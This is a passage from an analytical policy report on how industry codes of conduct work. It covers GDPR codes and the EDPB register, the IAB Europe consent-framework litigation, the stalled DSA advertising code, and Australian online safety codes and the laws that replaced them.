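Even good measurements over time would not show what would have happened without the code. Figures from before and after a platform dropped a measure would be more informative, particularly if a similar platform kept it. The 2025 withdrawals could have provided this comparison for fact-checking if anyone had measured prevalence consistently beforehand.

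Outsiders may now be able to do some of this work. Since 29 October 2025, a binding Commission act has set out how very large platforms must give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. KPMG notes that no researcher made a request during the period covered by the 2025 audits, which ended before the act took effect.

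## How many data protection codes were approved and used

Data protection codes are far more numerous than the disinformation and hate speech codes, but researchers have studied them much less. *Der Bedarf an theoretischer und empirischer Forschung zu den DSGVO-Verhaltenskodizes* (2022), an article from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that the literature mostly treats them as one example of self-regulation among others. The best evidence is an official register of the approved codes and the bodies that monitor them.

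### Codes under the 1995 directive

Reviews of the 1995 directive covered codes only superficially, but a few did exist. In 2003, the national data protection authorities jointly approved an EU-wide code from FEDMA, the European federation of the direct-marketing industry. In June 2009, the Spanish pharmaceutical association Farmaindustria registered a code on clinical research with Spain's data protection authority.

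One obstacle was disagreement about what a code was for. In a legal report, the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, says the essential requirement is that a code adds real value, citing the national authorities' 2015 opinion on a cloud computing code. *Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at Scale*, by SCOPE Europe, a Brussels organisation that monitors codes, reports that some people thought every code had to go beyond the law, perhaps significantly. A company that joined such a code would have taken on extra duties for little in return.

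The GDPR relaxed this requirement, because a code now only has to spell out how the law applies to a sector. SCOPE Europe adds that authorities have criticised codes for going further than the law. If that attitude is common, a GDPR code can become more precise over time but can hardly become stricter than the law.

### Thirty codes in the register

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) publishes the register, *Codes of conduct*, which had 39 entries in August 2026. At least 31 are codes, at least seven are national rules for accrediting monitoring bodies, and one is unidentified. A code for German credit agencies is listed twice, so there are at least 30 distinct codes.

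| Sector | National codes | EU-wide codes |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, insurance and business information | 5 | 0 |
| Advertising, telemarketing and market research | 4 | 0 |
| Health and clinical research | 3 | 1 |
| Cloud, internet and IT services | 2 | 2 |
| Employment | 3 | 0 |
| Energy and water metering | 3 | 0 |
| Notaries and accountants | 3 | 0 |
| Public bodies and parishes | 3 | 0 |
| Retail | 1 | 0 |
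| Total | 27 | 3 |

Austria has six of the national codes, Italy four, and Germany, Poland and Spain three each. Sixteen of the 27 member states have none. FEDMA's code, approved in 2003, has no successor in the register, where the only code specifically for direct marketing is Austrian.

Approvals have slowed. Of the 23 codes that can be dated, 16 were approved from 2020 to 2022 and seven in 2023 or later. Even if all seven undated codes were approved after 2022, the rate would still have fallen from more than five a year to fewer than four.

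Other official counts are lower. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map by the French authority, showed 21 codes in April and left out several in the register, such as those for Austrian insurance brokers and Danish parish councils.

The register also overstates how much of this activity is new. Farmaindustria's code, one of the 30, is dated February 2022 but developed from the 2009 code. The GDPR gave it a stronger legal basis and a formal monitoring body, almost four years after the law began to apply.

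### The EU Cloud code and its rival

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, one of the three EU-wide codes, covers companies that process data on their customers' behalf. Membership helps them reassure those customers.

The EU Cloud code took years to gain approval. Data protection authorities gave an opinion on a cloud code in 2015. SCOPE Europe began work in 2017 as a subsidiary of SRIW, a German association for self-regulation. By April 2019 it was monitoring the EU Cloud code without accreditation, as SRIW and SCOPE Europe told the EDPB in a consultation. The EDPB gave its opinion in May 2021, and the Belgian authority approved the code on 20 May, according to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*. SCOPE Europe became the first accredited monitoring body for an EU-wide code that month.

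The register lists SCOPE Europe as both the code's owner and its monitor, an arrangement the Belgian authority accepted. But SCOPE Europe also took part in negotiating the code's approval, so it is an interested party when it calls codes "an effective tool".

In the same month, the EDPB gave its opinion on a second cloud code, written by CISPE, an association of companies that rent out servers and storage. Between June and October 2021, the French authority accredited three outside bodies to monitor compliance with the code: EY CertifyPoint, Bureau Veritas Italia and LNE, a French testing laboratory. This separates the code's author from its monitors more clearly. However, if providers can choose among the three, a strict monitor may lose business to a lenient one. X's change of auditor raised the same worry under the DSA.

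Counting a code's members can also overstate how many services have passed an outside check. Under the rules in CISPE's *Public Register*, a provider that has only assessed itself may list a service as a "Candidate to the Code" for up to 12 months.

The EDPB's register doesn't give the number of members for either code, and it doesn't record complaints or sanctions. Readers therefore can't tell from the register whether a code's monitor regularly suspends members or has never opened a case.

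### Rewards that have not arrived

The GDPR offers codes two legal rewards that a company might value. One is general validity, which lets a code support data transfers outside the EU. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE argued in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) that such transfers would be a key factor in getting companies to join. The *ESOMAR, FEDMA, EFAMRO joint statement on Guidelines 04/2021 on codes of conduct* (October 2021) asked the EDPB to clarify how general validity would work. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on transfers in February 2022.

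The Commission still does not appear to have given any GDPR code general validity. The register lists all 30 codes as the same type, for organisations already subject to the GDPR, and more than four years after the guidelines, none is a tool for data transfers. JD Supra reported in 2021 that there were plans to add this function to both cloud codes.

The second reward is leniency when an authority decides on a fine. No well-known fine shows how much membership reduces the amount. The register does not include fines, and an authority may take a code into account informally when it decides not to open a case. Leibniz-HBI points out that companies and authorities often leave no written record of their dealings, so researchers would have to interview the people involved.

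Whether joining a code is worthwhile depends partly on how much membership would reduce a fine. Suppose a web host has a 1 percent chance each year of a €200,000 fine, an expected cost of €2,000. If membership would cut the fine by a quarter, it would save the host an expected €500 a year. If membership and monitoring cost €2,000 a year, the host should join only if it gains at least €1,500 in other ways, such as spending less on lawyers or winning customers who ask for proof of compliance. Cloud providers are more likely than most companies to have such customers, which may be why two of the three EU-wide codes are for them.

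### Slow approval, costly monitors or weak demand

Industry groups often blame the approval process, and several cases support them. Spain's advertising self-regulatory body, Autocontrol, filed its code in 2018. It then had to redesign its monitoring body after the EDPB issued guidelines and the AEPD published accreditation criteria, and submitted new papers in April 2020. The AEPD approved the code by early November, according to MLex's *Spanish advertising industry sees code of conduct approved by data watchdog* (2020). Spanish insurers waited two and a half years, from submitting their code on 5 December 2019 (AEPD, *Resolución de aprobación de código de conducta*) to receiving approval on 16 June 2022 (Pérez-Llorca, *Sector asegurador y protección de datos*, 2022).

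Part of this delay arose because a code for private companies needs a monitoring body, and authorities need criteria to accredit one. DIGITALEUROPE warned in April 2019 that associations could not submit codes until authorities had adopted these criteria. GDPR.pl, a Polish website that surveyed national authorities, also attributed the small number of codes to missing national rules and to late EU guidelines, which the EDPB adopted in June 2019.

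Approvals rose once the accreditation rules were in place, then slowed after 2022. Late rules can explain the slow start, but weak demand better explains the later slowdown. The early approvals may have been a backlog that included codes waiting since 2018, such as Autocontrol's, and few new applicants may have followed. The register lists accreditation rules for Ireland and Greece but no codes.

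Approval can also be fast. Luxembourg's temporary work sector presented its code in February 2025, according to CNPD's *GDPR Code of Conduct*, and the code is dated 13 August 2025 in the register. It covers one sector in one small country, so one authority could decide alone.

EU-wide codes are harder to get approved because other countries' authorities comment before the EDPB gives its opinion. The European pharmaceutical federation, EFPIA, announced that its code on clinical trials had reached the final phase of review before submission to the EDPB. It later said that it had submitted the code to the Belgian authority for formal assessment. The later announcement mentions the Draghi report on European competitiveness, so it dates from September 2024 or later. The register had no entry for the code in August 2026. Slow approval remains a serious explanation for why codes of this kind stall.

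Whether the cost of a monitoring body deters codes is easier to test, because the GDPR exempts public authorities and bodies from having one. If monitoring were the main obstacle, codes for public bodies should be common, but only five of the 30 codes are exempt: two for notaries, two from Portuguese public bodies and one for Danish parish councils. The test is imperfect because public bodies also have less to gain from a code, since they don't need to win customers and in some countries can't be fined.

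Austria provides some evidence on the other side. Three of its six codes come from bodies within the Austrian Economic Chamber and share a monitor, Austrian Standards plus, which should reduce the cost for each code. SCOPE Europe describes a similar saving. When it gained accreditation for a second code, the Dutch Data Pro Code, in February 2023, it kept its core procedures and adapted only the parts specific to that code. It wants authorities to accept procedures that another country's authority has already approved. This would serve its commercial interest, but the idea is sensible because differences in paperwork between countries add costs without protecting anyone's data.

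The three explanations reinforce one another. An association might accept a three-year wait and an expensive monitor if its members could then transfer data worldwide or count on smaller fines. Without a clear reward, even a short wait or a modest expense is enough to deter it. The most useful reform would therefore probably be to make the existing rewards work, for example by having authorities state in each fining decision how much a code reduced the fine.

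### Rules for small firms

Supporters of codes make a different argument, which doesn't depend on leniency. The GDPR is written in general terms, and a code can settle questions for a whole sector that a small company may not know how to answer, such as how long to keep a customer's records or how to respond to a request for them. ISPA's *General Data Protection Regulation Code of Conduct for Internet Service Providers* (2025), from the Austrian internet providers' association, aims to give providers legal certainty through a common understanding of their duties. Mondaq's *First code of conduct for the health sector* makes a similar point about the Polish code for public and private hospitals, approved in December 2023, whose members can rely on solutions that the authority has already accepted.

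Membership figures, if anyone compiled them, would probably understate this benefit, because the codes are public and a small clinic can copy the rules without joining or paying a monitor. The clinic would get most of the practical guidance but no formal legal credit. A code with few members may therefore still influence a sector, although free access also gives companies less reason to join.

The register records which associations wrote codes that an authority approved, and who agreed to monitor compliance with them. It can't show whether the codes change how companies handle data. A company could have followed every rule in its sector's code before the code existed, or it could join and change nothing until its monitor noticed.

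Complaints would be one way to measure the effect. Spanish telecoms operators used to have a protocol for settling customers' data protection complaints out of court. According to the text published by the AEPD, the protocol lacked some elements the GDPR requires of a code, so the operators drafted a code with Autocontrol's Advertising Jury as the monitor. A researcher could compare how quickly participating operators resolved complaints under the protocol and under the code, and how often customers still took their complaints to the authority.

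## Online advertising codes before regulators and courts

The Transparency and Consent Framework, written by the online advertising trade association IAB Europe, sets rules for the consent banners on many websites and apps. It is probably the privacy code that European internet users meet most often, but no authority has approved it as a GDPR code, and it is not in the data protection authorities' register. It began as self-regulation, and a Belgian regulator, the EU's Court of Justice and a Brussels appeal court have since ruled on it.

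### How companies sell a targeted advertisement

Advertisers spent about €63 billion on online advertising in the EU in 2025, according to *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* (Dachwitz, 2026). Software buys and sells most advertisements automatically. In a widely used method called real-time bidding, it auctions each advertising space in a fraction of a second (Jaursch, 2024, *What DSA codes of conduct for online advertising can achieve*).

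When someone opens a news article with room for a banner, the publisher's software offers the space on an exchange, which sends out a bid request describing the page, the device and what companies have guessed about the reader. Software acting for advertisers decides how much to bid. A shoe shop may offer more than usual because the reader looked at running shoes the day before. The winner's advertisement appears as the page loads. Hundreds of companies may bid in one auction, and thousands may receive the data, including companies that never win.

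Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent before it stores a cookie on someone's device or reads one. The GDPR separately requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one such basis, and courts and regulators have increasingly treated it as the only workable one for behavioural advertising, according to Clifford Chance's *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025). Companies use consent banners to try to meet both requirements before the ad auction starts.

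### Icons, opt-outs and Do Not Track

Under the industry's first privacy codes, companies could track people unless they objected. In the United States, the Network Advertising Initiative offered a web page where people could opt out of targeting by its members. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, published principles in 2009 and began placing an "AdChoices" icon on advertisements in 2010. European associations adopted a similar icon and opt-out site soon afterwards. In December 2011, the EU's data protection authorities said that following the European code did not satisfy the ePrivacy Directive, which required people to agree beforehand.

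Few people used the opt-out. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du examined transactions on an advertising exchange. Only 0.23 percent of the American advertisements they studied went to users who had opted out. The evidence from Europe was similar.

Many people didn't understand the icon, so such a low rate may not mean that most didn't mind targeted advertising. Pedro Leon and colleagues tested it and other notices on 1,505 people for a 2012 study, *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Privacy Disclosures Communicate to Users?* Most participants thought clicking would make more advertisements pop up. More participants believed it would let them buy advertising space than knew it would let them opt out.

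Companies' compliance was uneven too. In 2011, Saranga Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that most members of the American programmes met some of the requirements, but many targeted advertisements still lacked the required notice two years after the Alliance published its principles. That year, Jonathan Mayer of Stanford University tested the opt-outs of 64 members of the Network Advertising Initiative and found that 33 left tracking cookies in place. This did not necessarily break the code, which required members to stop targeting people who opted out but let them keep collecting data. But at least eight of the 33 had promised in their own policies to stop tracking.

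Do Not Track was a simpler idea, in which a user would change one browser setting and the browser would signal every website not to track them. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group in 2011. In 2012 the Alliance promised to honour a browser signal. But companies and privacy advocates in the working group could not agree on what a website had to stop doing when it received one. Microsoft then switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and the Alliance told its members that they could ignore a choice the user had not made. The Alliance left the working group in 2013. The Consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard.

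The money at stake helps explain why the industry kept the icon and abandoned the signal. Johnson, Shriver and Du found that advertisements shown to opted-out users earned 52 percent less than comparable ones. At an opt-out rate of 0.23 percent, the loss is about 0.1 percent of revenue. In a 2018 survey by DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, about 23 percent of American adults said they had turned on Do Not Track. If a similar share of advertisements had lost 52 percent of their value, the industry would have lost about 12 percent of its revenue. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the price gap would stay the same and mixes survey answers with sales data. It still fits the bargaining model, in which companies accept an expensive promise only if they fear an expensive law, and Congress never passed such a law.

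### How the consent framework works

Under the GDPR, silence did not count as consent, so an opt-out page was no longer enough. IAB Europe launched the Transparency and Consent Framework in April 2018, a month before the law began to apply.

An advertising company that wants to take part registers with IAB Europe and declares what it wants to use data for. IAB Europe publishes the entries in a weekly file, which contained 953 companies in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Global Vendor List*). A publisher then installs a consent management platform, the software that shows the banner. This software turns the visitor's choices into a machine-readable signal (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consent management platform*).

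The signal is a line of characters called the TC String. It travels with the bid request, and each recipient should check whether it has permission. If the reader of the news article allowed the site to measure advertisements but refused personalised ones, the shoe shop's software should not use yesterday's browsing to set its bid. The string cannot block anything itself, so the reader depends on every recipient to comply with it.

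### From the Belgian decision to the Court of Justice

Complaints from several countries went to the Belgian Data Protection Authority because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. On 2 February 2022 the authority fined the association €250,000 and gave it two months to propose a plan for bringing the framework into compliance. The other data protection authorities concerned endorsed the decision.

The case depended on whether IAB Europe was a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. IAB Europe argued that it only wrote the rules. The authority found that it was a joint controller, sharing responsibility with the companies using the framework for both the strings and the advertising those companies based on them.

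IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 that court criticised the authority's fact-finding and referred two questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a string is personal data if someone can link it by reasonable means to an identifier, such as the IP address of the user's device, and so identify the user. This applies even though IAB Europe would need its members' help to do so.

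The Court also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller for the strings, because it influenced their use for its own purposes and set binding rules for them. In *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), IAB Europe disputes a factual assumption behind this holding, that companies had to accept the framework to join the association. It says several members do not use the framework at all.

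On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, then used its full powers to decide the case itself and confirmed the fine, as the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) explains. According to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*, the main procedural fault was that the authority had not properly investigated whether the strings were personal data.

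| Question | Belgian authority, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2024 | Market Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the string personal data? | Yes | Yes, if someone can reasonably link it to a person | Yes |
| Is IAB Europe jointly responsible for the strings? | Yes | Yes, if the Brussels court confirms the facts | Yes |
| Is it jointly responsible for the advertising that follows? | Yes | Not automatically | No |

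Both sides could claim victory. In *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which supported the complaints, quotes the judgment to show that IAB Europe shares responsibility for the strings with every company in the framework. IAB Europe emphasises that its responsibility is limited to the strings.

Narrowing IAB Europe's responsibility then undid most of the remedy. The Belgian authority had approved the association's plan in January 2023, giving it six months to carry the plan out. Several measures were based on the assumption that the association was responsible for the advertising itself. According to IAB Europe (2026), the Market Court annulled the approval in January 2026 because it was too broad and because the authority had not let the association comment first. The authority therefore had to make a new decision, almost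 four years after its first.

### A slightly stricter code and an answerable author

The framework's text became stricter during the case. The GDPR lets a company use some data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. The original framework let companies rely on this for personalised advertising. Version 2.2, which IAB Europe released in May 2023, removed that option for personalising advertising and content. IAB Europe says it made such changes to address data protection authorities' concerns, and that some came from the plan the Belgian authority had approved.

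Version 2.2 appeared ten months before the Court of Justice ruled and two years before the final judgment in 2025. Pressure from regulators therefore changed the text before any court had settled the law. The final judgment concerned version 2.0, so it did not decide whether a banner built on version 2.2 collects valid consent.

The litigation added nothing to the framework's legal effect, and companies that use it gained none of the credit that the GDPR gives members of an approved code. The fine was also small, at about €262 for each of the 953 listed companies if they shared it equally. The action plan, which the court sent back, would have cost the industry more.

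The main change is that people can now hold IAB Europe responsible for how its framework creates and uses the strings, even though the association never sees their data. This helps users, who would otherwise have to pursue hundreds of companies separately over a defect in the rules those companies share.

IAB Europe warns that the ruling may discourage other organisations from writing standards. It has an interest in saying so, but the incentive exists, because the Court of Justice relied partly on the fact that the framework's rules are binding. An association that published only optional advice would have less influence over how companies use data, and so less risk of liability. Holding associations responsible for their codes could therefore lead to weaker codes, unless regulators also reward associations that write strict ones. The Belgian case doesn't show whether codes have become weaker.

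### The advertising code that was due in 2025

Article 46 of the DSA requires the Commission to encourage and facilitate voluntary advertising codes covering the whole chain of companies between advertiser and user. As quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the codes should provide transparency "beyond the requirements of Articles 26 and 39". Those two articles already require platforms to label advertisements and very large platforms to keep public databases of them. The codes should also address how intermediaries pass on information for the labels and databases, and how companies explain the way they make money from people's data.

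Under *Article 46*, the Commission was to encourage the development of codes by 18 February 2025 and their application by 18 August 2025. In January 2025 it told companies that it would hold workshops to assess whether any code was needed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Online advertising sector could face codes of conduct under EU digital rulebook*). It launched the workshop series on 11 February, a week before the first deadline (European Commission, 2025).

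The thematic sessions took place between 4 and 19 March, after that deadline. They covered the use of data, harmful advertisements and disinformation, fraud, and transparency between businesses. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025) described the Commission as "intentionally non-committal about the outcome". In May, Clifford Chance still considered it an open question whether a code should go beyond the DSA's existing rules.

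No advertising code under Article 46 is known to exist as of December 2026. When Compact reviewed the DSA early that year, the only codes it listed as part of the system were those on hate speech and disinformation. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a consultation for its evaluation of the DSA. The evaluation will cover codes of conduct and should finish by November 2027, but the Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, does not mention an advertising code.

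This is partly because the article requires the Commission to encourage codes but doesn't require anyone to write or sign one, so both dates could pass without any company breaking the law.

The companies it was most important to add to the code also had the least reason to join. Jaursch points out that a code could reach exchanges and other intermediaries that the DSA's own rules do not cover. But these companies would face no direct sanction for breaking it. Suppose a very large platform and a small exchange both promise to disclose every fee they take from an advertiser. Only the platform has to pay an auditor to check its promise each year. The exchange would have to disclose its fees, while rivals that didn't sign could keep theirs secret.

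Advertisers might have been expected to push for one. Dachwitz cites an estimate that fraud, such as automated clicks on advertisements that nobody saw, may have taken a quarter of EU online advertising spending in 2025, or nearly €16 billion. More transparency would help advertisers avoid such losses, but an intermediary that takes a share of each sale has less to gain from it.

The threat of a new law was also weak. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which would have replaced the directive on cookies. An earlier attempt to secure voluntary pledges on cookie banners had failed for lack of support. In October 2025, CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission should clarify and enforce existing law before adding more. It warned that removing personal data from real-time bidding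 could drive companies to exchange the data in less transparent ways. That is possible, but it is a reason not to let companies choose how they exchange data, and so not to rely on a voluntary code.

Not writing the code may have been the better choice. Jaursch advised the Commission to drop the idea if it could agree only on a summary of existing commitments. Such a code could have given companies credit for participating and made the problem look solved. The Commission has announced no decision showing that it reasoned this way, and the gap in the rules remains.

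The consultancy AWO studied that gap for the European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) and concluded that the DSA had not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising work. According to Dachwitz, the study found that neither industry initiatives nor EU laws had solved the market's main problems.

The Commission has since worked on narrower measures. In November 2026 it began collecting evidence for guidelines on platforms' advertising databases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The guidelines could settle some of the technical questions that Article 46 left to a code, though only for very large platforms. If the Commission returns to a code, it may have to involve data protection authorities, because the EDPB's *Guidelines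 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) call for them to take part, where appropriate, in developing DSA codes.

### Binding promises from TikTok and a fine for X

While the advertising code stalled, the Commission enforced the DSA's own advertising rules. On 5 December 2025 it decided two cases about the databases that Article 39 requires very large platforms to maintain. Platforms must keep each advertisement in these databases while it runs and for a year afterwards, so that researchers and authorities can look for scams or political manipulation.

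The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and published preliminary findings in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into TikTok's compliance*. TikTok then offered to show advertisements as users had seen them, including their links, and to update the database within 24 hours. It also promised to publish advertisers' targeting choices and add search filters. The Commission accepted these commitments and made them binding under Article 71 of the DSA. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* gives deadlines of two to twelve months.

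TikTok's promises resemble a code in that the company proposed them and avoided a finding that it had broken the law. Unlike with a code, the Commission can fine TikTok simply for breaking one of these promises.

X did not reach such a settlement. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty for breaking the DSA. The fine covered the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, its barriers to researchers, and its advertising database. The database lacked key information, including what an advertisement was about and who had paid for it, and delays made it hard to search. It reportedly accounted for €35 million of the fine, 140 times the fine on IAB Europe.

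The TikTok case went from opening to binding commitments in less than 22 months. By December 2026, almost 22 months had passed since the first deadline for an advertising code, and no draft was public. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the code, because Article 39 lists what a database must contain, whereas agreeing a code would have meant settling questions that the legislature left open and winning over companies outside the DSA. Enforcement got results where a specific duty already existed, but it did nothing about the exchanges that handle the shoe shop's bid, because Article 39 does not apply to them.

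### Liability and ordinary compliance

A ruling settles whether a company or association broke a specific rule. It can also settle what a term means for everyone else, as the Court of Justice did for "personal data". But regulators choose which cases to bring, so we cannot infer how many companies break the rules from the share that lose in court.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, a 2020 study by Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, examined 1,426 European websites that used the consent framework. On 141 sites, the software recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice, and on 27 it recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Detailed tests of 560 sites found at least one suspected violation on 54 percent of them. The Belgian case against IAB Europe could not have produced these figures, but it addressed whether the association shared the blame, which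 the study could not decide.

The study predates version 2.2, so its rates may no longer hold. Repeating it on the same kinds of site would show whether the stricter text changed what banners do, though other enforcement against cookie banners could also explain any improvement.

Researchers could test TikTok's commitments in a similar way. If the Commission counted the deadlines from its decision, the last ones passed in early December 2026. Researchers could ask volunteers to record the advertisements they see on TikTok, then look for each one in the database. If the volunteers recorded 1,000 advertisements and the researchers could find only 920, 8% would be missing, whatever the Commission had concluded about TikTok's legal duties.

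## Codes that were replaced by binding rules or never finished

The European Commission can encourage an advertising code, but it can't write one if the industry doesn't. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has more power. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft codes for each part of the internet industry and submit them to the Commissioner, who can make a draft enforceable by registering it if it protects the public well enough, or write a binding standard if it doesn't.

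A registered code applies to every company in its part of the industry without companies signing it, so none can leave it or drop unwelcome commitments the way platforms did with the EU's disinformation code in 2025.

### Australia's power to refuse a draft

The Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, had worked with industry associations on the codes since mid-2021, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner rejects registration of two online safety codes*. The first phase covered the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. On 31 March 2023 the associations resubmitted eight drafts. eSafety accepted the five for social media, internet providers, equipment makers, app stores and hosting services. They took effect that December.

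On 31 May eSafety refused to register two more codes because they lacked "appropriate community safeguards", the legal test for registration. One covered messaging, dating sites and online games, and the other covered websites, apps and file storage such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive. The main disagreement was over child abuse images that the authorities had already identified. eSafety thought the codes should require some email, messaging and storage services to look for these images, and the drafts did not.

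The Commissioner held back her decision on the eighth draft, for search engines, because search companies had begun adding generative AI to their products. She asked the industry to deal with the new risks. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, she registered the search engine code on 12 September 2023. The regulator had obtained changes in under four months without writing a rule itself.

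For the two sectors whose codes it had refused, eSafety invited comments on draft standards in November 2023. The final standards took effect on 22 December 2024, a year after the first five codes. eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content* says that they also cover some generative AI services, which may include apps that "nudify" photographs and lack effective controls. The standards kept the industry's method of sorting services by risk and giving the riskiest ones the most duties. eSafety added a duty to detect known abuse images where this is technically feasible, but it did not require companies to weaken encryption.

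The regulator can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaks a standard, but it must first order a company that breaks a code to comply. Parliament can strike down a standard, but industry codes do not go through parliamentary scrutiny, according to eSafety. Parliament therefore has less control over the rules that the industry wrote, which is an odd result for anyone who shares Griffin's concern about rules made without a vote.

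The second phase concerned children's access to pornography and other unsuitable content. eSafety registered three of the nine drafts and asked for further safety commitments on the rest. It registered the other six on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. This time, the regulator did not have to write a standard. Bargaining theory would predict this, since companies had already seen two refusals and knew that the threat of an imposed standard was real. But the second phase may also have been easier because it did not require settling how services should search private files and messages for illegal images.

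The regulator has used its powers at least once against a company outside the large platforms. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company that ran popular nudify services, and the company withdrew them from Australia two months later. One withdrawal is not enough evidence to tell whether abuse material has become less common.

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a broader law that now overlaps with the codes. It followed an independent review of the Online Safety Act, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and strengthen the protection of under-18s against pornography. When the law passed, six of the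 nine second-phase codes on that subject had been in effect for less than nine months. The bill as introduced also covered games, apps and AI chatbots, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*.

### A disinformation code without the same backing

No Australian regulator had a similar power over disinformation. After an inquiry by the competition authority, the government asked platforms in 2019 to write a voluntary code. DIGI, a trade association for technology companies, published one in February 2021, and Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft were among the first to sign. DIGI also helped draft the online safety codes, where the regulator did have such a power.

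The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, could report on the disinformation code but could not enforce it. DIGI issued an updated version in December 2022. During a referendum campaign in 2023, X left its users without a proper way to report misinformation. A complaints committee set up under the code removed X from the list of signatories, which was the heaviest sanction available but little deterrent to the company.

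In 2024 the government introduced a bill that would have let the media regulator register codes on disinformation and write standards where voluntary efforts fell short. Opponents argued that it threatened free speech. The bill passed the lower house, but the government withdrew it in November because it could not win a majority in the Senate, so the disinformation code remained voluntary.

The different outcomes may reflect the codes' subjects as well as the regulator's power. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, while most disinformation is lawful. Companies and officials therefore disagree more about what a disinformation code should require, and the same disagreement helped to defeat the bill. This may explain both why the disinformation code was weaker and why it had no backstop.

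### Three codes that gave way to laws

The UK government published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors and smart speakers, in October 2018. Officials and the National Cyber Security Centre wrote its 13 guidelines with advice from industry, and companies could pledge to follow them. Adoption was slow. The government began consulting on legislation in 2019, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. The Act's security duties took effect on 29 April 2024.

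Those duties come from the first three guidelines. Manufacturers can't give every device the same default password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and they must state how long they will provide security updates. The last duty is much weaker than the original guideline, which asked manufacturers to keep software up to date. A company that promises only three months of updates for a baby monitor meets this duty if it publishes the period.

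The other ten guidelines, such as those on encrypting data and making it easy to delete, did not become legal duties. However, a European technical standard, completed in 2020, was based on the code and kept more of it than the law did. A manufacturer that follows the relevant parts of the standard counts as meeting the British requirements.

Phone chargers took much longer. In June 2009 ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, agreed to make smartphones work with a common charger based on the micro-USB connector. They wrote the agreement themselves after the Commission threatened to legislate. A company could comply by offering an adaptor, so Apple kept its own connector. By the Commission's count, the agreement helped reduce the types of charger on the market from about 30 to three.

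The agreement lapsed in 2014, and the Commission spent several years seeking another. In 2018 manufacturers offered one that would still have let them use their own connectors on phones, which the Commission found inadequate. After pressure from the European Parliament, the Commission proposed a law in September 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in November 2022. New phones, tablets and many other small devices have needed a USB-C port since 28 December 2024. The directive kept the 2009 agreement's aim but not its choice of connector, and closed the gap that adaptors had left.

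A 2018 EU regulation on non-personal data required the Commission to encourage the industry to write codes that would help business customers move between cloud providers. The industry was to finish the codes by November 2019 and apply them by May 2020. SWIPO, a working group of providers and customers, produced two codes at about the time required. They dealt mainly with disclosure. A provider had to tell customers how they could move their data, in which formats and at what cost, but it did not have to make the move cheap or quick.

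The Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022, nine months before its deadline for evaluating the codes. Lawmakers cited the codes' limited uptake as one reason for binding rules. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It caps the customer's notice period at two months, normally allows 30 days for the switch, and bans switching charges from January 2027. Its disclosure duties resemble those in the codes, but the limits on time and price are new.

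### The children's design code

The European Commission promised a code on age-appropriate design in its May 2022 strategy for children online. That December, its *Apply to become a member of the Commission special group* (2022) called for people to help draft the code. The group included trade associations, children's charities, academics and the LEGO Group, and first met on 13 July 2023. Eurochild, a children's rights network that joined, described the planned code as voluntary and as a way to help implement Article 28 of the DSA, which requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

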